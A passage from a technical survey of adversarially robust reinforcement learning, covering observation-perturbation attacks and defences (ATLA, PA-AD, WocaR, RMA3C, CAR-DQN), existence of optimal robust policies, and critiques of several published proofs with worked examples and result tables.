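Memory helped little when agents trained without an adversary. ATLA without memory scored below SA-PPO on all four robots, although the paper's text reports the opposite for Hopper and Walker2d. Combining memory, the learned adversary and the SA-PPO penalty did best on all four. Increasing the penalty weight κ did not make up for the lack of a learned adversary on Hopper, where no tested value brought SA-PPO up to the score of ATLA with memory under attack, and κ = 1 cut SA-PPO's score without an attack to 1,436.

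Alternating training may not settle on a good policy. In the three-state example, suppose the agent starts with the Bellman-optimal policy and each side in turn plays an exact, memoryless best response to the other. The adversary again shows S2 in S1, and S1 elsewhere, so the agent earns 0. The agent learns to read these signals in reverse and earns 100. The adversary then goes back to signals that mislead the new policy, and the agent can return to its original policy. Every policy in this cycle has a worst-case value of 0. PPO's small steps and random actions reduce these swings but do not guarantee convergence.

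### How stronger attacks lowered the scores

A learned adversary that must output a whole image has too many choices to learn well. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced PA-AD, which splits the task in two. A learning component picks the direction in which to push the agent's action probabilities, and a separate optimization finds the allowed observation that pushes them furthest that way. They proved that an optimal choice of directions yields a strongest adversary.

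On Pong with a budget of only 0.0002, an ordinary DQN agent scored 20 points against the 2021 learned adversary and −21 against PA-AD. Sun and colleagues also tested robust agents, including their own PA-ATLA, which follows the ATLA scheme with PA-AD as the adversary. The ATLA rows below are for recurrent agents with the SA penalty. Robust Sarsa, the 2020 attack, uses a separately trained estimate of action values.

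| Robot and agent | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d, ATLA | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d, PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant, ATLA | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant, PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Within about a year, the best available estimate of SA-PPO's worst-case reward on Ant dropped from 3,412 to −1,296, although the agent had not changed. A designer who required a minimum reward of 2,000 and tested for it with the Robust Sarsa attack would have approved an agent that fell far below that minimum.

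The same caution applies to PA-ATLA's own figures, because PA-AD is not always the most damaging attack in practice. On Hopper, PA-ATLA scored 2,521 under PA-AD but 1,529 under the older learned adversary.

### WocaR: estimating the worst case without an attacker

ATLA and PA-ATLA need extra play to train the adversary. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoided this with a method called WocaR, which learns a worst-case value from the experience that the agent collects anyway. Let A(s′) be the set of actions that the current policy takes on at least one observation in B(s′). The worst-case action value U(s, a) satisfies

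U(s, a) = E [ R(s, a) + γ min_{a′ ∈ A(s′)} U(s′, a′) ]

This is the worst-case recursion from the SA-MDP, written for a deterministic policy and for state-action pairs. The exact set A(s′) is hard to compute, so WocaR uses bounds on the network to find a set that contains it. Any extra actions can only lower the minimum, so solving the recursion exactly with this set would give a lower bound on the true worst-case value. WocaR approximates that solution with a second network, and Liang and colleagues found that its estimates followed the trend of the measured scores but not their scale.

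WocaR adds two weighted terms to the usual loss. One favours actions with a high U. The other penalizes changes of action within B(s), with more weight on states where the choice of action matters, such as when the ball is near the agent's paddle in Pong.

On BankHeist, under the PA-AD attack with a budget of 3/255, WocaR scored 754, RADIAL 508 and SA-DQN 489. All three scored between 1,176 and 1,214 under the PGD attack, so testing with PGD alone would have missed most of this difference. On the Walker robot, Liang and colleagues reported that WocaR's worst-case score was 20% higher than PA-ATLA's, with about half the training samples.

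The three-state example shows why WocaR needs the penalty on changes as well as the estimate U. Under the Bellman-optimal policy, the adversary can trigger either action in any state. The worst-case future return is therefore always 0, and U(s, a) equals the immediate reward. The Bellman-optimal policy already takes the action with the highest U in each state, so choosing by U alone leaves the policy unchanged, even though its worst-case value is 0. The adversary controls what the agent sees now as well as later, but U is calculated as if the agent could choose its current action based on the true state and the adversary interfered only afterward.

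### The approach in 2025 and 2026

ATLA and PA-ATLA use on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which learn from experience collected by the current policy. Off-policy algorithms reuse stored experience and usually need less of it, but they are hard to combine with a learned adversary because the adversary learns from the behavior of a fixed agent, while the agent keeps changing.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate adversary. For a fixed policy, the adversary's value is the agent's value with the sign reversed, so a single value function can serve both. The method also replaces the hard limit on the adversary with a penalty for departing from a reference distribution, such as a uniform one over B(s). The agent then trains against a softened worst case computed from the method's own value estimates, without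 additional interaction with the environment. The method builds on soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm for continuous actions.

Robustness to small pixel changes may not carry over to other disturbances. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) compared ordinary agents with agents trained by RADIAL and by the SA penalty on a double DQN. The ordinary agents were more robust to changes in brightness, contrast and rotation.

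The designer also still has to choose κ, the weight on robustness. In the 2026 method of Andam and colleagues, the designer chooses a floor d instead. Training can check that floor only with an estimate of the worst case, and the designer still has to know which floors are achievable.

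## 2022 to 2024: weaker definitions of the best policy

An ORP must do at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. Several groups dropped this requirement and judged policies by a single number, such as the average worst-case value over starting states. In finite problems, there is always a policy with the best average and one with the highest guaranteed minimum. Other groups looked for an equilibrium between the agent and the adversary, but such an equilibrium may not exist.

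### No best policy for teams

Han and colleagues extended the SA-MDP to teams of agents that share one reward. In their state-adversarial Markov game, each agent has its own adversary, which chooses what that agent sees. Their example of a team with no ORP has two agents, two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99, and each adversary may show its agent either state.

| True state | Agents pick the same action | Agents pick different actions |
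|---|---|---|
| s1 | reward 1, move to s2 | reward 0, stay |
| s2 | reward 0, move to s1 | reward 1, stay |

If one agent always picks the first action and the other always picks the second, they earn 0 from s1 and 100 from s2. If both flip fair coins, they earn 50 from either state. The conflict is the same as in the three-state example. To earn 100 from s2, the agents must pick different actions whatever they see, so they never leave s1.

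The adversaries can also show the two agents different states. If each agent switches actions with the state it observes, and the two agents act differently whenever they observe the same state, the adversaries can make their actions match by showing s1 to one and s2 to the other. Han and colleagues overlooked this when they sorted the 16 deterministic policies and treated such pairs as immune to attack, but their proof does not depend on that mistake.

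### A best policy on average

Han and colleagues proposed a "robust agent policy" as the replacement. It maximizes

Σ_s μ(s) W_π(s)

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The adversary is as strong as before. A single adversary does the most harm from every state, so it also does the most harm on average.

Their existence theorem covers finite problems, and for a single agent with a stationary policy the proof is short.

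1. A stationary policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action at each observation. The possible lists form a closed and bounded set.
2. Against a fixed adversary, the policy's values solve a system of linear equations. The coefficients change continuously with the probabilities, and the system always has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. The values therefore change continuously too.
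3. Zhang and colleagues showed that some deterministic adversary is always among the strongest. There are only finitely many deterministic adversaries (27 in the three-state example), so W_π(s) is the minimum of finitely many continuous functions. Such a minimum is itself continuous.
4. The weighted average of the W_π(s) is then continuous as well, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set attains its maximum.

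Han and colleagues prove continuity differently, by cutting the return off after n steps. This leaves a finite sum that is continuous in both the agents' and the adversaries' policies. The missing rewards add up to at most a constant times γⁿ, so the error goes to zero at the same rate for all policies.

The argument works for any single number that depends continuously on the worst-case values. It applies to the lowest worst-case value over all states, so some policy maximizes that value. It also applies to the largest shortfall from the best attainable values W°(s), so there is a smallest tolerance δ that some policy can meet. But it does not prove that an ORP exists, because different policies may maximize W_π(S1) and W_π(S2).

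When an ORP exists, any policy with the highest average is also an ORP, provided every state has some chance of being the starting state. This is because the ORP itself has the highest average, and a policy can match that average only by matching the ORP at every state. A policy with the highest possible floor may not be an ORP, because the floor depends only on the worst state and the policy can do worse than necessary in other states.

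The theorem does not cover continuous sensor readings. With infinitely many observations, policies no longer form a bounded set of finite lists, and some may come ever closer to the best average without any policy reaching it.

### The average and the floor in the three-state example

Suppose the agent in the three-state example is equally likely to start in S1, S2 or S3. Action A1 keeps the agent in its current state, and A2 moves it to the next state in the cycle. If the agent ignores its observations, the three states therefore remain equally likely at every step. A1 is rewarded in two of the states and A2 in only one, so such an agent does best by always picking A1. Its average reward is then 2/3 per step, or 200/3 (about 66.7) in total.

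The agent cannot improve on this by using its observations, since the adversary can show it the same one at every step. Memory does not help either, because the agent would remember only its own actions and that one observation, which give no information about where it started.

The highest floor is still about 60.7, but it requires a different policy, in which the agent picks A2 with probability q of about 0.097 whatever it sees. In the table, "half in S1" means that the agent starts in S1 half of the time and in S2 and S3 a quarter of the time each.

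| Aim | Best q, roughly | Value from S1 | From S2 | From S3 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average, equal starts | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Best average, half in S1 | 0.05 | 59.3 | 70.3 | 65.3 | 65.0 |
| Highest floor | 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 63.3 |

When all starting states are equally likely, the policy with the highest average value earns nothing from S1, which accounts for a third of starts. Maximizing the lowest value across starting states instead raises the value from S1 to about 60.7 and lowers the average by about 3 points. A designer who sets a strict constraint would probably accept the lower average, but would have no reason to if judging policies by the average alone.

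A small error in the assumed starting probabilities can also change which policy looks best. If S2 and S3 stay equally likely, "always A1" stops being the best policy once the agent starts in S1 more than about 33.6% of the time.

In the two-agent game, the average can fail to distinguish between policies. If the two starting states are equally likely, they remain so for any team that ignores its observations. Matching actions are rewarded in one state and differing actions in the other, so every such team earns 50 on average. A team that earns 0 from s1 and 100 from s2 therefore has the same average as one that earns 50 from both.

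### How well the averaged objective trained teams

Han and colleagues turned their objective into a training method called RMA3C. Each agent has a network that chooses actions and an adversary network. Both train at the same time, the action network to raise the team's return and the adversary to lower it. A third network, shared by the team, estimates returns from the true state.

They tested it in simulated two-dimensional worlds. In cooperative navigation, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. In exchange target, each of two agents must reach a landmark that only the other agent knows. In keep-away, an opponent tries to keep an agent from its target. In physical deception, two agents try to hide from an opponent which landmark is the target. The adversaries could shift each coordinate of an observation by up to 1.0.

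The table gives rewards under attack, averaged over 2,000 episodes and 10 runs. Higher is better, so among negative rewards, the one closest to zero is best. MADDPG and MAPPO are standard methods for training teams, and M3DDPG is a version of MADDPG that guards against badly behaved partners.

| Method | Cooperative navigation | Exchange target | Keep-away | Physical deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
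| MADDPG | −537.6 | −71.7 | −14.7 | −0.95 |
| M3DDPG | −515.9 | −70.7 | −13.5 | −0.70 |
| MAPPO | −572.4 | −109.3 | not run | not run |
| RMA3C | −400.8 | −50.2 | −9.6 | 1.23 |

In cooperative navigation, RMA3C under attack came close to the −388.6 that MADDPG scored with accurate observations. Han and colleagues report an improvement of up to 54% over MAPPO, the weakest method, in the exchange target environment. The improvement over the best older method was 22% to 29% in the three environments where all scores were negative, but only about 1% in cooperative navigation with six agents.

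Han and colleagues attacked the teams with adversaries saved from RMA3C's own training and did not train new ones against each finished team, so a stronger attack might lower any of these scores. The theorem also doesn't cover these experiments, because positions are continuous and two of the worlds include opponents with their own goals. Han and colleagues point out that their objective is not well defined when agents have different rewards, and that simultaneous training may not converge.

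### Why the best defence is hard to compute

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, studied how hard it is to find a best policy. A proof that one exists does not provide a practical way to find it. They treated defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker then picks the most harmful response. As with Han and colleagues, the agent's score is its expected return for a given distribution of starting states.

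The attacker may alter the true state, the observation, the agent's action or the reward. Finding the best attack on a fixed policy means solving an ordinary MDP, whichever of these the attacker can alter. This can be done in polynomial time if the rewards take finitely many values.

Defence against altered observations is much harder. McMahan and colleagues proved that finding even an approximately best policy is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP. This holds even when the agent and the attacker can use only current information. Even against a single known attack, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, for which finding a nearly best memoryless policy is NP-hard.

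If the attacker cannot alter observations and the environment is fully observable, the agent always knows its true state, so the conflict between states disappears. A best stationary defence can then be computed in polynomial time against an attacker who only wants to lower the return, even if that attacker can alter actions and true states.

McMahan and colleagues also tried their methods on a 10-by-10 grid with lava. The agent had 20 steps to reach the opposite corner, earned 1 for each step on which it reached or stayed at the goal, and lost 20 each time it entered lava. The attacker could interfere only in two unguarded corner regions. The best ordinary policy earned 3 without an attack, but −100 when the attacker altered its observations and −160 when the attacker altered its actions. The defended policy took a path between the two regions and still earned 3. Unlike the three-state example,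 this grid has a safe route that earns the full reward.

### Equilibria between agents and adversaries

Han and colleagues also considered a "robust total Nash equilibrium", in which no agent can raise the return by changing its policy alone, and no adversary can lower it by changing its own. Both conditions must hold from every starting state.

With one agent, this requirement is at least as strict as an ORP. Let π be the agent's policy in the equilibrium and ν the adversary's, and let V_{π,ν}(s) be the resulting return from s. Any other policy ρ then satisfies

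W_ρ(s) ≤ V_{ρ,ν}(s) ≤ V_{π,ν}(s) = W_π(s)

The first step holds because ρ may have a stronger adversary than ν. The second holds because the agent cannot gain by switching from π to ρ, and the equality holds because no adversary does more harm to π than ν does. So π is an ORP. The three-state example has no ORP and therefore no equilibrium of this kind.

Han and colleagues' proof of non-existence uses a different game, which does have an equilibrium. Their game changes the first row of the earlier table so that in s1 the agents stay if their actions match and move to s2 if they differ. Suppose both agents choose their actions by flipping fair coins. Whatever one agent does, its action matches the other's with probability one half, and the adversaries have no influence. Nobody can gain by deviating alone, so the coin flips are an equilibrium. The theorem still holds, because the three-state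 example is a valid counterexample with a team of one.

An equilibrium can also be a poor solution. In the changed game, the coin-flip policies earn 50 from either state. A team whose actions always differ earns 99 from s1 and 100 from s2, but both agents would have to change their policies to earn this.

Because an equilibrium may not exist, *RoMFAC* (2022), a method for large groups of agents, instead bounds the loss under attack in terms of changes in action probabilities. The bound uses the same constant as Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues.

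*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) presents a theorem that an equilibrium exists if the agents share one reward, the problem is finite, and in each true state the adversary's actions correspond one-to-one to the observations it can produce. The three-state example meets these conditions if the adversary's actions are "show S1", "show S2" and "show S3". But it has no equilibrium, so the theorem cannot be right as stated.

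The gap arises when the proof joins the agents' parts of separate equilibria, one for each true state, into a single policy. The agents do not know the true state, and two of these equilibria may require different behaviour on the same observation. Han and colleagues describe this obstacle in their own paper.

An equilibrium exists if the adversary must use one fixed one-to-one relabelling of the states. Han and colleagues proved that this restriction turns the problem into an ordinary Markov game with renamed states. In the three-state example, suppose the adversary always shows S2 for S1, S3 for S2 and S1 for S3. An agent trained with this relabelling can earn 100 from every state. But the same agent earns nothing from S1 if the adversary then shows the true states. This adversary cannot respond to the agent's policy, so the result gives no protection against the worst case.

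The experiments by He and colleagues do not depend on the general theorem. In a two-player game similar to the one above, coin flips are an equilibrium worth exactly 50, and their learning method reached 49.99 after 7,500 steps. They also trained neural-network agents in several simulated worlds. Under attack, these agents beat MADDPG and M3DDPG in nearly every case. With accurate observations, they beat both in only one of the five standard worlds, a predator-prey game. He and colleagues also extended their definition of equilibrium to agents that use a fixed number of recent observations. Giving the agents this memory raised their scores in all five worlds.

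### Keeping several policies, or limiting how attacks change

A policy designed for the strongest attack may earn less than it could when the attack is weak or absent. In the three-state example, the policy with the highest worst-case return earns only about 60.7 from S1 when observations are accurate, while the Bellman-optimal policy earns 100.

*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) therefore proposes keeping a finite set of policies and choosing among them during deployment. Training searches for non-dominated policies, meaning that no other policy does at least as well against every attacker. In the three-state example, neither policy dominates the other, because one does better without an attack and the other does better under the strongest attack. An agent that kept both could start with the Bellman-optimal policy and switch if its rewards stopped.

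This approach gives up the idea of a single fixed policy. The agent needs feedback during use to tell which policy is working, and it can lose reward before it switches. In some environments the first mistake is fatal, so the agent cannot recover by switching.

Another approach restricts how the adversary's errors can change over time. An SA-MDP lets the adversary choose a new error at every step, but a miscalibrated sensor, for instance, tends to be wrong by a similar amount from one moment to the next. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studies errors linked over time. Its method, GRAD, treats the problem as a game between the agent and the adversary in which neither has full information, and trains both towards an approximate equilibrium. On simulated control tasks, GRAD was more robust than earlier methods to both linked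 and unlinked errors.

An ORP may still not exist when observation errors are linked over time. Suppose the adversary in the three-state example can choose any first observation but must then keep showing it while the true state stays the same. A policy that earns 100 from S2 must still pick A1 on every observation, so the earlier proof applies.

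## 2024 to 2025: a proof of existence when perturbations leave the best action unchanged

The 2020 definition of an ORP can also stay unchanged if the adversary is weaker. In 2024, Li and colleagues proved that an ORP exists whenever no perturbation changes which action is best. The ORP is then the Bellman-optimal policy, so robustness does not reduce the return when there is no attack. They also argued that real tasks nearly always come close to meeting this condition. The theorem is sound and has a very short proof, but the argument about real tasks is much weaker.

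### Intrinsic neighbourhoods

Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with accurate observations. The best actions at s are those with the highest Q*(s, a), and there can be more than one if they tie. Li and colleagues define the intrinsic neighbourhood of s as the allowed observations that have the same best actions as s:

B*(s) = { o ∈ B(s) : argmax_a Q*(o, a) = argmax_a Q*(s, a) }

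Here argmax_a stands for the set of best actions. The consistency assumption is that B*(s) = B(s) at every state.

A year later, the same group recast the consistency assumption as a restriction on the adversary in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In their intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP), the adversary must pick its observation from B*(s), even if B(s) is larger. The consistency assumption may be false for a given environment, but every SA-MDP has a corresponding ISA-MDP, because observations outside B*(s) can always be deleted. However, a theorem about the ISA-MDP applies to the original problem only if the deleted observations did not matter.

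Real measurement errors are not subject to this restriction. Suppose a car should steer left when its position is below 0.5 and right when it is above, and the perturbation budget is 0.05. At a true position of 0.501, the adversary in the ISA-MDP can show any position from just above 0.5 up to 0.551, but it cannot show 0.499, even though that error is only 0.002.

### Why the Bellman-optimal policy is then robust

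1. In state s, the adversary shows some observation o from B*(s). The Bellman-optimal policy picks an action that is best at o. By the definition of B*(s), that action is also best at s.
2. The agent therefore takes a best action at every step, whatever the adversary does. Its worst-case value from s is V*(s), the highest value that any policy reaches without an attack.
3. Any other policy, together with its adversary, is just another way of choosing actions in the ordinary MDP. It cannot earn more than V*(s).

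So an adversary who cannot change the best action cannot hurt an agent that always takes it. Step 3 also covers policies with memory, because memory does not help in an ordinary MDP. The appendix proof by Li and colleagues is longer and compares the Bellman-optimal policy only with stationary policies.

The proof works under a weaker condition than the consistency assumption. A policy loses nothing under attack as long as each action it takes on an observation is best in every true state that can produce that observation, even if those states have different sets of best actions. In the earlier example with the states "start", "good" and "bad", only left is best at "start", while left and right tie at "good". The adversary can show "good" at "start", so the consistency assumption fails, but the policy "left, left, left" still loses nothing.

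In this example, a policy can count as an ORP in the ISA-MDP and still be vulnerable to the original adversary. The ISA-MDP's adversary is not allowed to show "good" at "start", so every Bellman-optimal policy counts as an ORP. One of them, "left, right, right", earns 0 from "start" against the original adversary.

### The three-state example under the restriction

The theorem is consistent with the 2020 counterexample because it excludes the perturbations the counterexample relies on. The last two columns give the worst-case value of the Bellman-optimal policy.

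| True state | Best action | Intrinsic neighbourhood | Any state may be shown | Intrinsic neighbourhoods only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | A2 | S1 | 0 | 100 |
| S2 | A1 | S2, S3 | 0 | 100 |
| S3 | A1 | S2, S3 | 0 | 100 |

The restricted adversary can make the agent confuse S2 only with S3, which does no harm. All three states violate the consistency assumption because the original adversary can show the agent any state in each of them.

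In this example, Q* is 100 for the best action and 99 for the other. One wrong action loses only 1 because Q* is defined for an agent that acts optimally from the next step on. The original adversary can cause the same mistake at every step, in which case the agent loses all 100.

### The consistent adversarial robust operator

Li and colleagues reached their theorem through an operator, a rule that turns one guess at the action values into another. Their consistent adversarial robust (CAR) operator T is

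(T Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E_s′ [ min_{o ∈ B(s′)} Q(s′, a_Q(o)) ]

where a_Q(o) is the action with the highest Q(o, a). The agent receives the reward r(s, a) and moves to s′. There the adversary shows o, the agent picks the action that looks best at o, and Q gives the value of that action in the true state s′. WocaR's recursion has the same form, but it evaluates a fixed policy. Here the policy changes whenever Q changes.

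Applying the Bellman equation brings any two guesses closer together, but applying the CAR operator can move them further apart. In the three-state example with the original adversary, suppose two guesses both assign A1 a value of 100 and A2 a value of 0 in S2 and S3. In S1, the first guess assigns 1 to A1 and 0 to A2, and the second assigns 0 to A1 and 1 to A2. The guesses differ by at most 1.

Under the first guess, A1 looks best everywhere, so the adversary has no influence in S2. The operator's output for A2 in S1 is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Under the second guess, the adversary can show S1 when the true state is S2. The agent then picks A2, which is worth 0 in S2, so the operator's output for A2 in S1 is 1. The difference has grown from 1 to 99.

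Li and colleagues make the same point with two functions on an interval, but their example needs a correction. They put the next state at −ε/2, from which the adversary can reach observations that trigger the worse action under both functions, so both give the same result. The example works if the next state is at −3ε/4.

Without this shrinking property, the operator may have no solution or several, and applying it repeatedly may not converge. If the consistency assumption holds, every allowed observation leads the agent to a best action at s′. The minimum then has no effect, which leaves the ordinary Bellman equation, so Q* is a solution.

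Both papers also state that the optimal worst-case action values solve the CAR equation whenever they exist. The proof defines these values using a separate best policy for each state and action, and under that definition the three-state example is a counterexample. Taking A2 in S1 is worth 100, since "always A1" earns 100 from S2. But these values make A2 the best action in S1, so the adversary can show S1 when the true state is S2 and cause the agent to take A2 there, which is worth 99. The operator therefore returns 1 + 0.99 × 99 = 99.01 for A2 in S1, not 100. The existence theorem does not depend on this claim about the CAR equation.

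For ISA-MDPs with smooth rewards and transitions, Li and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the operator gives a result within 2γεL/(1 − γ) of Q*, where L depends on how quickly the rewards and transition probabilities change from state to state. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 10L. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, L includes a term equal to 99 times the rate of change of the transition probabilities, so the bound can easily exceed 100, the largest possible return. The smoothness condition also excludes most deterministic environments, because two certain outcomes count as completely different distributions even if the resulting states differ only slightly.

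### How many states break the assumption?

A state is exceptional if B*(s) is smaller than B(s). In their conference talk, Li and colleagues described the consistency assumption as "mild" and the set of exceptional states as "nearly empty". In their 2025 paper, they call the difference between an ISA-MDP and an SA-MDP "negligible" in complex environments. If they are right, the existence theorem would cover nearly every practical problem.

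The supporting theorem assumes finitely many actions and a d-dimensional state space, with B(s) containing all states within ε of s. Under these assumptions, every exceptional state lies within ε of a state where the best actions tie or where Q* jumps and the best action changes. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that exceptional states fill a volume of roughly ε^d in complex tasks.

They prove a bound of this size in an appendix, but only under the stronger conditions that Q* is continuous and there are finitely many ties. Each tie then accounts for at most one ball of radius ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^d. Both papers remark that ties are this rare in practical tasks, but neither proves it.

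The theorem about ties and jumps also requires a state space without gaps, because its proof takes the nearest state with a different best action and assumes that the points in between are also states. The three-state example has no ties or jumps, yet all of its states are exceptional.

On a state space without gaps, the consistency assumption is strong. If it holds, the chains of small perturbations described earlier imply that the same action is best in every state, so an agent could take it without looking at its observations.

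Suppose instead that different actions are best in different regions and that Q* is continuous. On any path from one region to another, the first action's lead must shrink to zero at some point, where it ties with another action. On a line, one tied point is enough to separate the regions. In a square, a path can go around any finite number of points, so the ties must form a curve, and in a cube they must form a surface.

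The ε^d bound therefore covers few cases. In two or more dimensions, finitely many ties cannot separate regions with different best actions, so the bound applies only when a single action is best everywhere. In one dimension, the best action can change, but ε^d equals ε.

The region within distance ε of a smooth boundary of area A has a volume of about 2εA. For example, if one action is best in the left half of a unit square and another in the right half, a budget of ε = 0.05 makes the exceptional states a strip 0.1 wide, which is 10% of the square. The estimate ε² gives 0.25%, forty times less.

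The gap widens with more dimensions. In the table, every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and the budget of 0.05 applies to each coordinate separately, as in most experiments. The best action changes either when the first coordinate passes 0.5 or when the average of all coordinates does. The 17-coordinate case matches the number of readings that describe the Walker2d robot.

| Dimensions | Exceptional share, first coordinate decides | Exceptional share, average decides | ε^d |
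|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 10% | 22% | 0.0125% |
| 17 | 10% | about 52% | less than 10⁻²⁰ % |

The share grows in the third column because the adversary can shift every coordinate in the same direction, while the average of many coordinates is rarely far from 0.5. For 84 by 84 greyscale images, the size Li and colleagues use, a budget of 1/255 would make about 75% of all images exceptional if the best action depended on whether the average brightness was above 0.5. No Atari game works like this, but the calculation shows that a tiny budget and a high dimension do not by themselves make exceptional states rare.

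Jumps in Q* do not help the estimate. Li and colleagues point out that in many tasks with sparse rewards, Q* is continuous except on a set of zero volume, but the states within ε of such a set can still have positive volume. For example, a line in a square has zero area, but the points within ε of it fill a strip.

Li and colleagues' own one-dimensional example, which they use in both papers to study errors in learned action values, has an exceptional set of order ε. The state is a position s between −1 and 1. One action moves the agent a small step to the right and gives a reward of ks, with k > 0, and the other moves it to the left and gives −ks. Going right is best when s is positive, and going left is best when s is negative. They calculate that the states open to a harmful perturbation have a total length of 2ε, plus a term for the error in the learned values. With ε = 0.05, 2ε is 5%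 of the interval. A later theorem of theirs also gives 2ε, but without limiting the number of dimensions, which does not fit their estimate of ε^d.

### Why volume is a poor measure

An ORP has to be best from every state, so even a small set of exceptional states can prevent one from existing. The example with positions from −1 to 1 has no ORP for any positive budget.

From s = ε/2, "always right" earns V*(s) under any attack, because it ignores its observations. An ORP would have to match this, so it must go right on every observation the adversary can show there, including 0. From s = −ε/2, "always left" also earns V*(s), so an ORP must go left on the observation 0. No policy can do both, so no ORP exists here. This is the same argument as in 2020, applied to an environment where 95% of the states satisfy the consistency condition.

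However, the agent loses reward only if it starts in a small region around 0. If it starts more than ε away from 0, the adversary cannot make it see the wrong side, and the Bellman-optimal policy moves it further from the boundary at every step, so it loses no reward. If it starts well within ε of 0, the adversary can keep it near 0 and deprive it of nearly all its reward.

In other tasks, the best actions lead the agent towards the boundary. Suppose an agent on the same interval moves left or right in steps of 0.001 and earns more the closer it is to 0. It should go left from positive positions and right from negative ones. With a budget of 0.05, the exceptional states again make up 5% of the interval, but an agent that plays well spends almost all its time in them. The same happens when an agent balances a pole or keeps a car in its lane.

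Agents that spend the same share of time in exceptional states can lose very different amounts of reward. In the balancing task, the adversary can push the agent to a distance of about 0.05 from the centre and hold it there. The agent still earns about 0.95 per step if the reward at position s is 1 − |s|, but almost nothing if the reward falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at a distance of 0.05. The exceptional states and the agent's behaviour are the same in both cases.

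A designer therefore needs to know how often the agent comes near a boundary, how much harm a wrong action does there, and whether the adversary can cause the mistake repeatedly, and volume measures none of these.

### What the Atari evidence supports

The consistency assumption looks most plausible for images. Li and colleagues show pairs of original and perturbed screens from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. The ball, cars and trucks are in the same places in both images of each pair, so the best move seems unlikely to differ.

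The distance between screens supports this intuition better than volume does. The screens that occur in a game are a tiny, scattered selection of all possible images. When the ball in Pong moves, some pixels normally change by much more than 2/255, so with a budget of 1/255, no perturbed image could come from both the old screen and the new one. If this holds for every pair of screens that need different actions, an agent could in principle act correctly on every perturbed image, and an ORP would exist. Researchers could test this condition on recorded play.

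This argument does not justify the assumption as Li and colleagues state it. Their definition compares Q* at the true state with Q* at the perturbed one, so the perturbed image must also be a state. The game of Pong cannot produce a screen with faint noise, and its rules define no best action for one. If every image did count as a state, the problem of chains of small perturbations would return.

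Li and colleagues also ran attack experiments, training agents with their method, CAR-DQN, on four Atari games with five random seeds. Throughout training, the agents scored nearly the same with and without a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255. They take this as confirmation that the ORP and the Bellman-optimal policy are the same.

The experiments show that an agent can score well in these games and resist the attacks tried at this budget. But they do not test the consistency assumption, because nobody knows Q* for these games, and the attack searches for images that change the network's preferred action, which may differ from the best one. Matching scores could also come from a robust but suboptimal policy.

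Low scores would not refute the assumption either. On RoadRunner, one CAR-DQN agent's score fell from about 49,400 without an attack to 15,600 at a budget of 5/255. That perturbation does not move the trucks, so more likely the network, which was trained for a budget of 1/255, misreads the image.

### Continuous actions

Both existence proofs assume finitely many actions, but the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues also includes tests on simulated robots, which choose the strength of each motor from a continuous range. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, restate the ISA-MDP and test only on such robots. They write that robustness and optimality are in principle aligned "in most practical tasks", even though ordinary and robust training lead to different policies in their experiments.

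The short proof works for continuous actions, provided that best actions exist. But the intrinsic neighbourhoods may contain almost no states. For example, a robot's best motor strength usually changes slightly whenever its position does, so two nearby states rarely have exactly the same best action.

Suppose the state is a number s between −1 and 1 that never changes, and the agent picks a number a at each step and earns 1 − (a − s)². The best action is a = s, so no two states share a best action, and B*(s) contains only s. The adversary in the ISA-MDP therefore cannot change what the agent observes, and the existence theorem reduces to the one for ordinary MDPs.

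In the original SA-MDP, every state is exceptional for any positive budget, even though Q* is continuous and there are no ties. The theorem that places exceptional states near ties or jumps therefore also fails without the assumption of finitely many actions.

This SA-MDP has no ORP. For any fixed number c, the policy "always pick c" earns 100 from the state s = c, so an ORP would have to earn 100 from every state. It would therefore have to pick s on every observation in B(s), which is impossible because these sets overlap. Yet the attack does little harm. With a budget of 0.05, the Bellman-optimal policy picks a number at most 0.05 away from s, so it loses at most 0.0025 per step and 0.25 in total.

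No policy can reduce its largest loss below 0.25. Two states 0.1 apart can both produce the observation halfway between them, and whatever the agent does there, it loses at least 0.0025 per step on average in one of the two. So 0.25 is the smallest tolerance δ that any policy can meet at every state.

For continuous actions, it makes more sense to ask how much a wrong action costs than whether the best action changes. Suppose that acting on any allowed observation lowers Q* at the true state by at most η:

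max_a Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, a*(o)) ≤ η for every s and every o in B(s)

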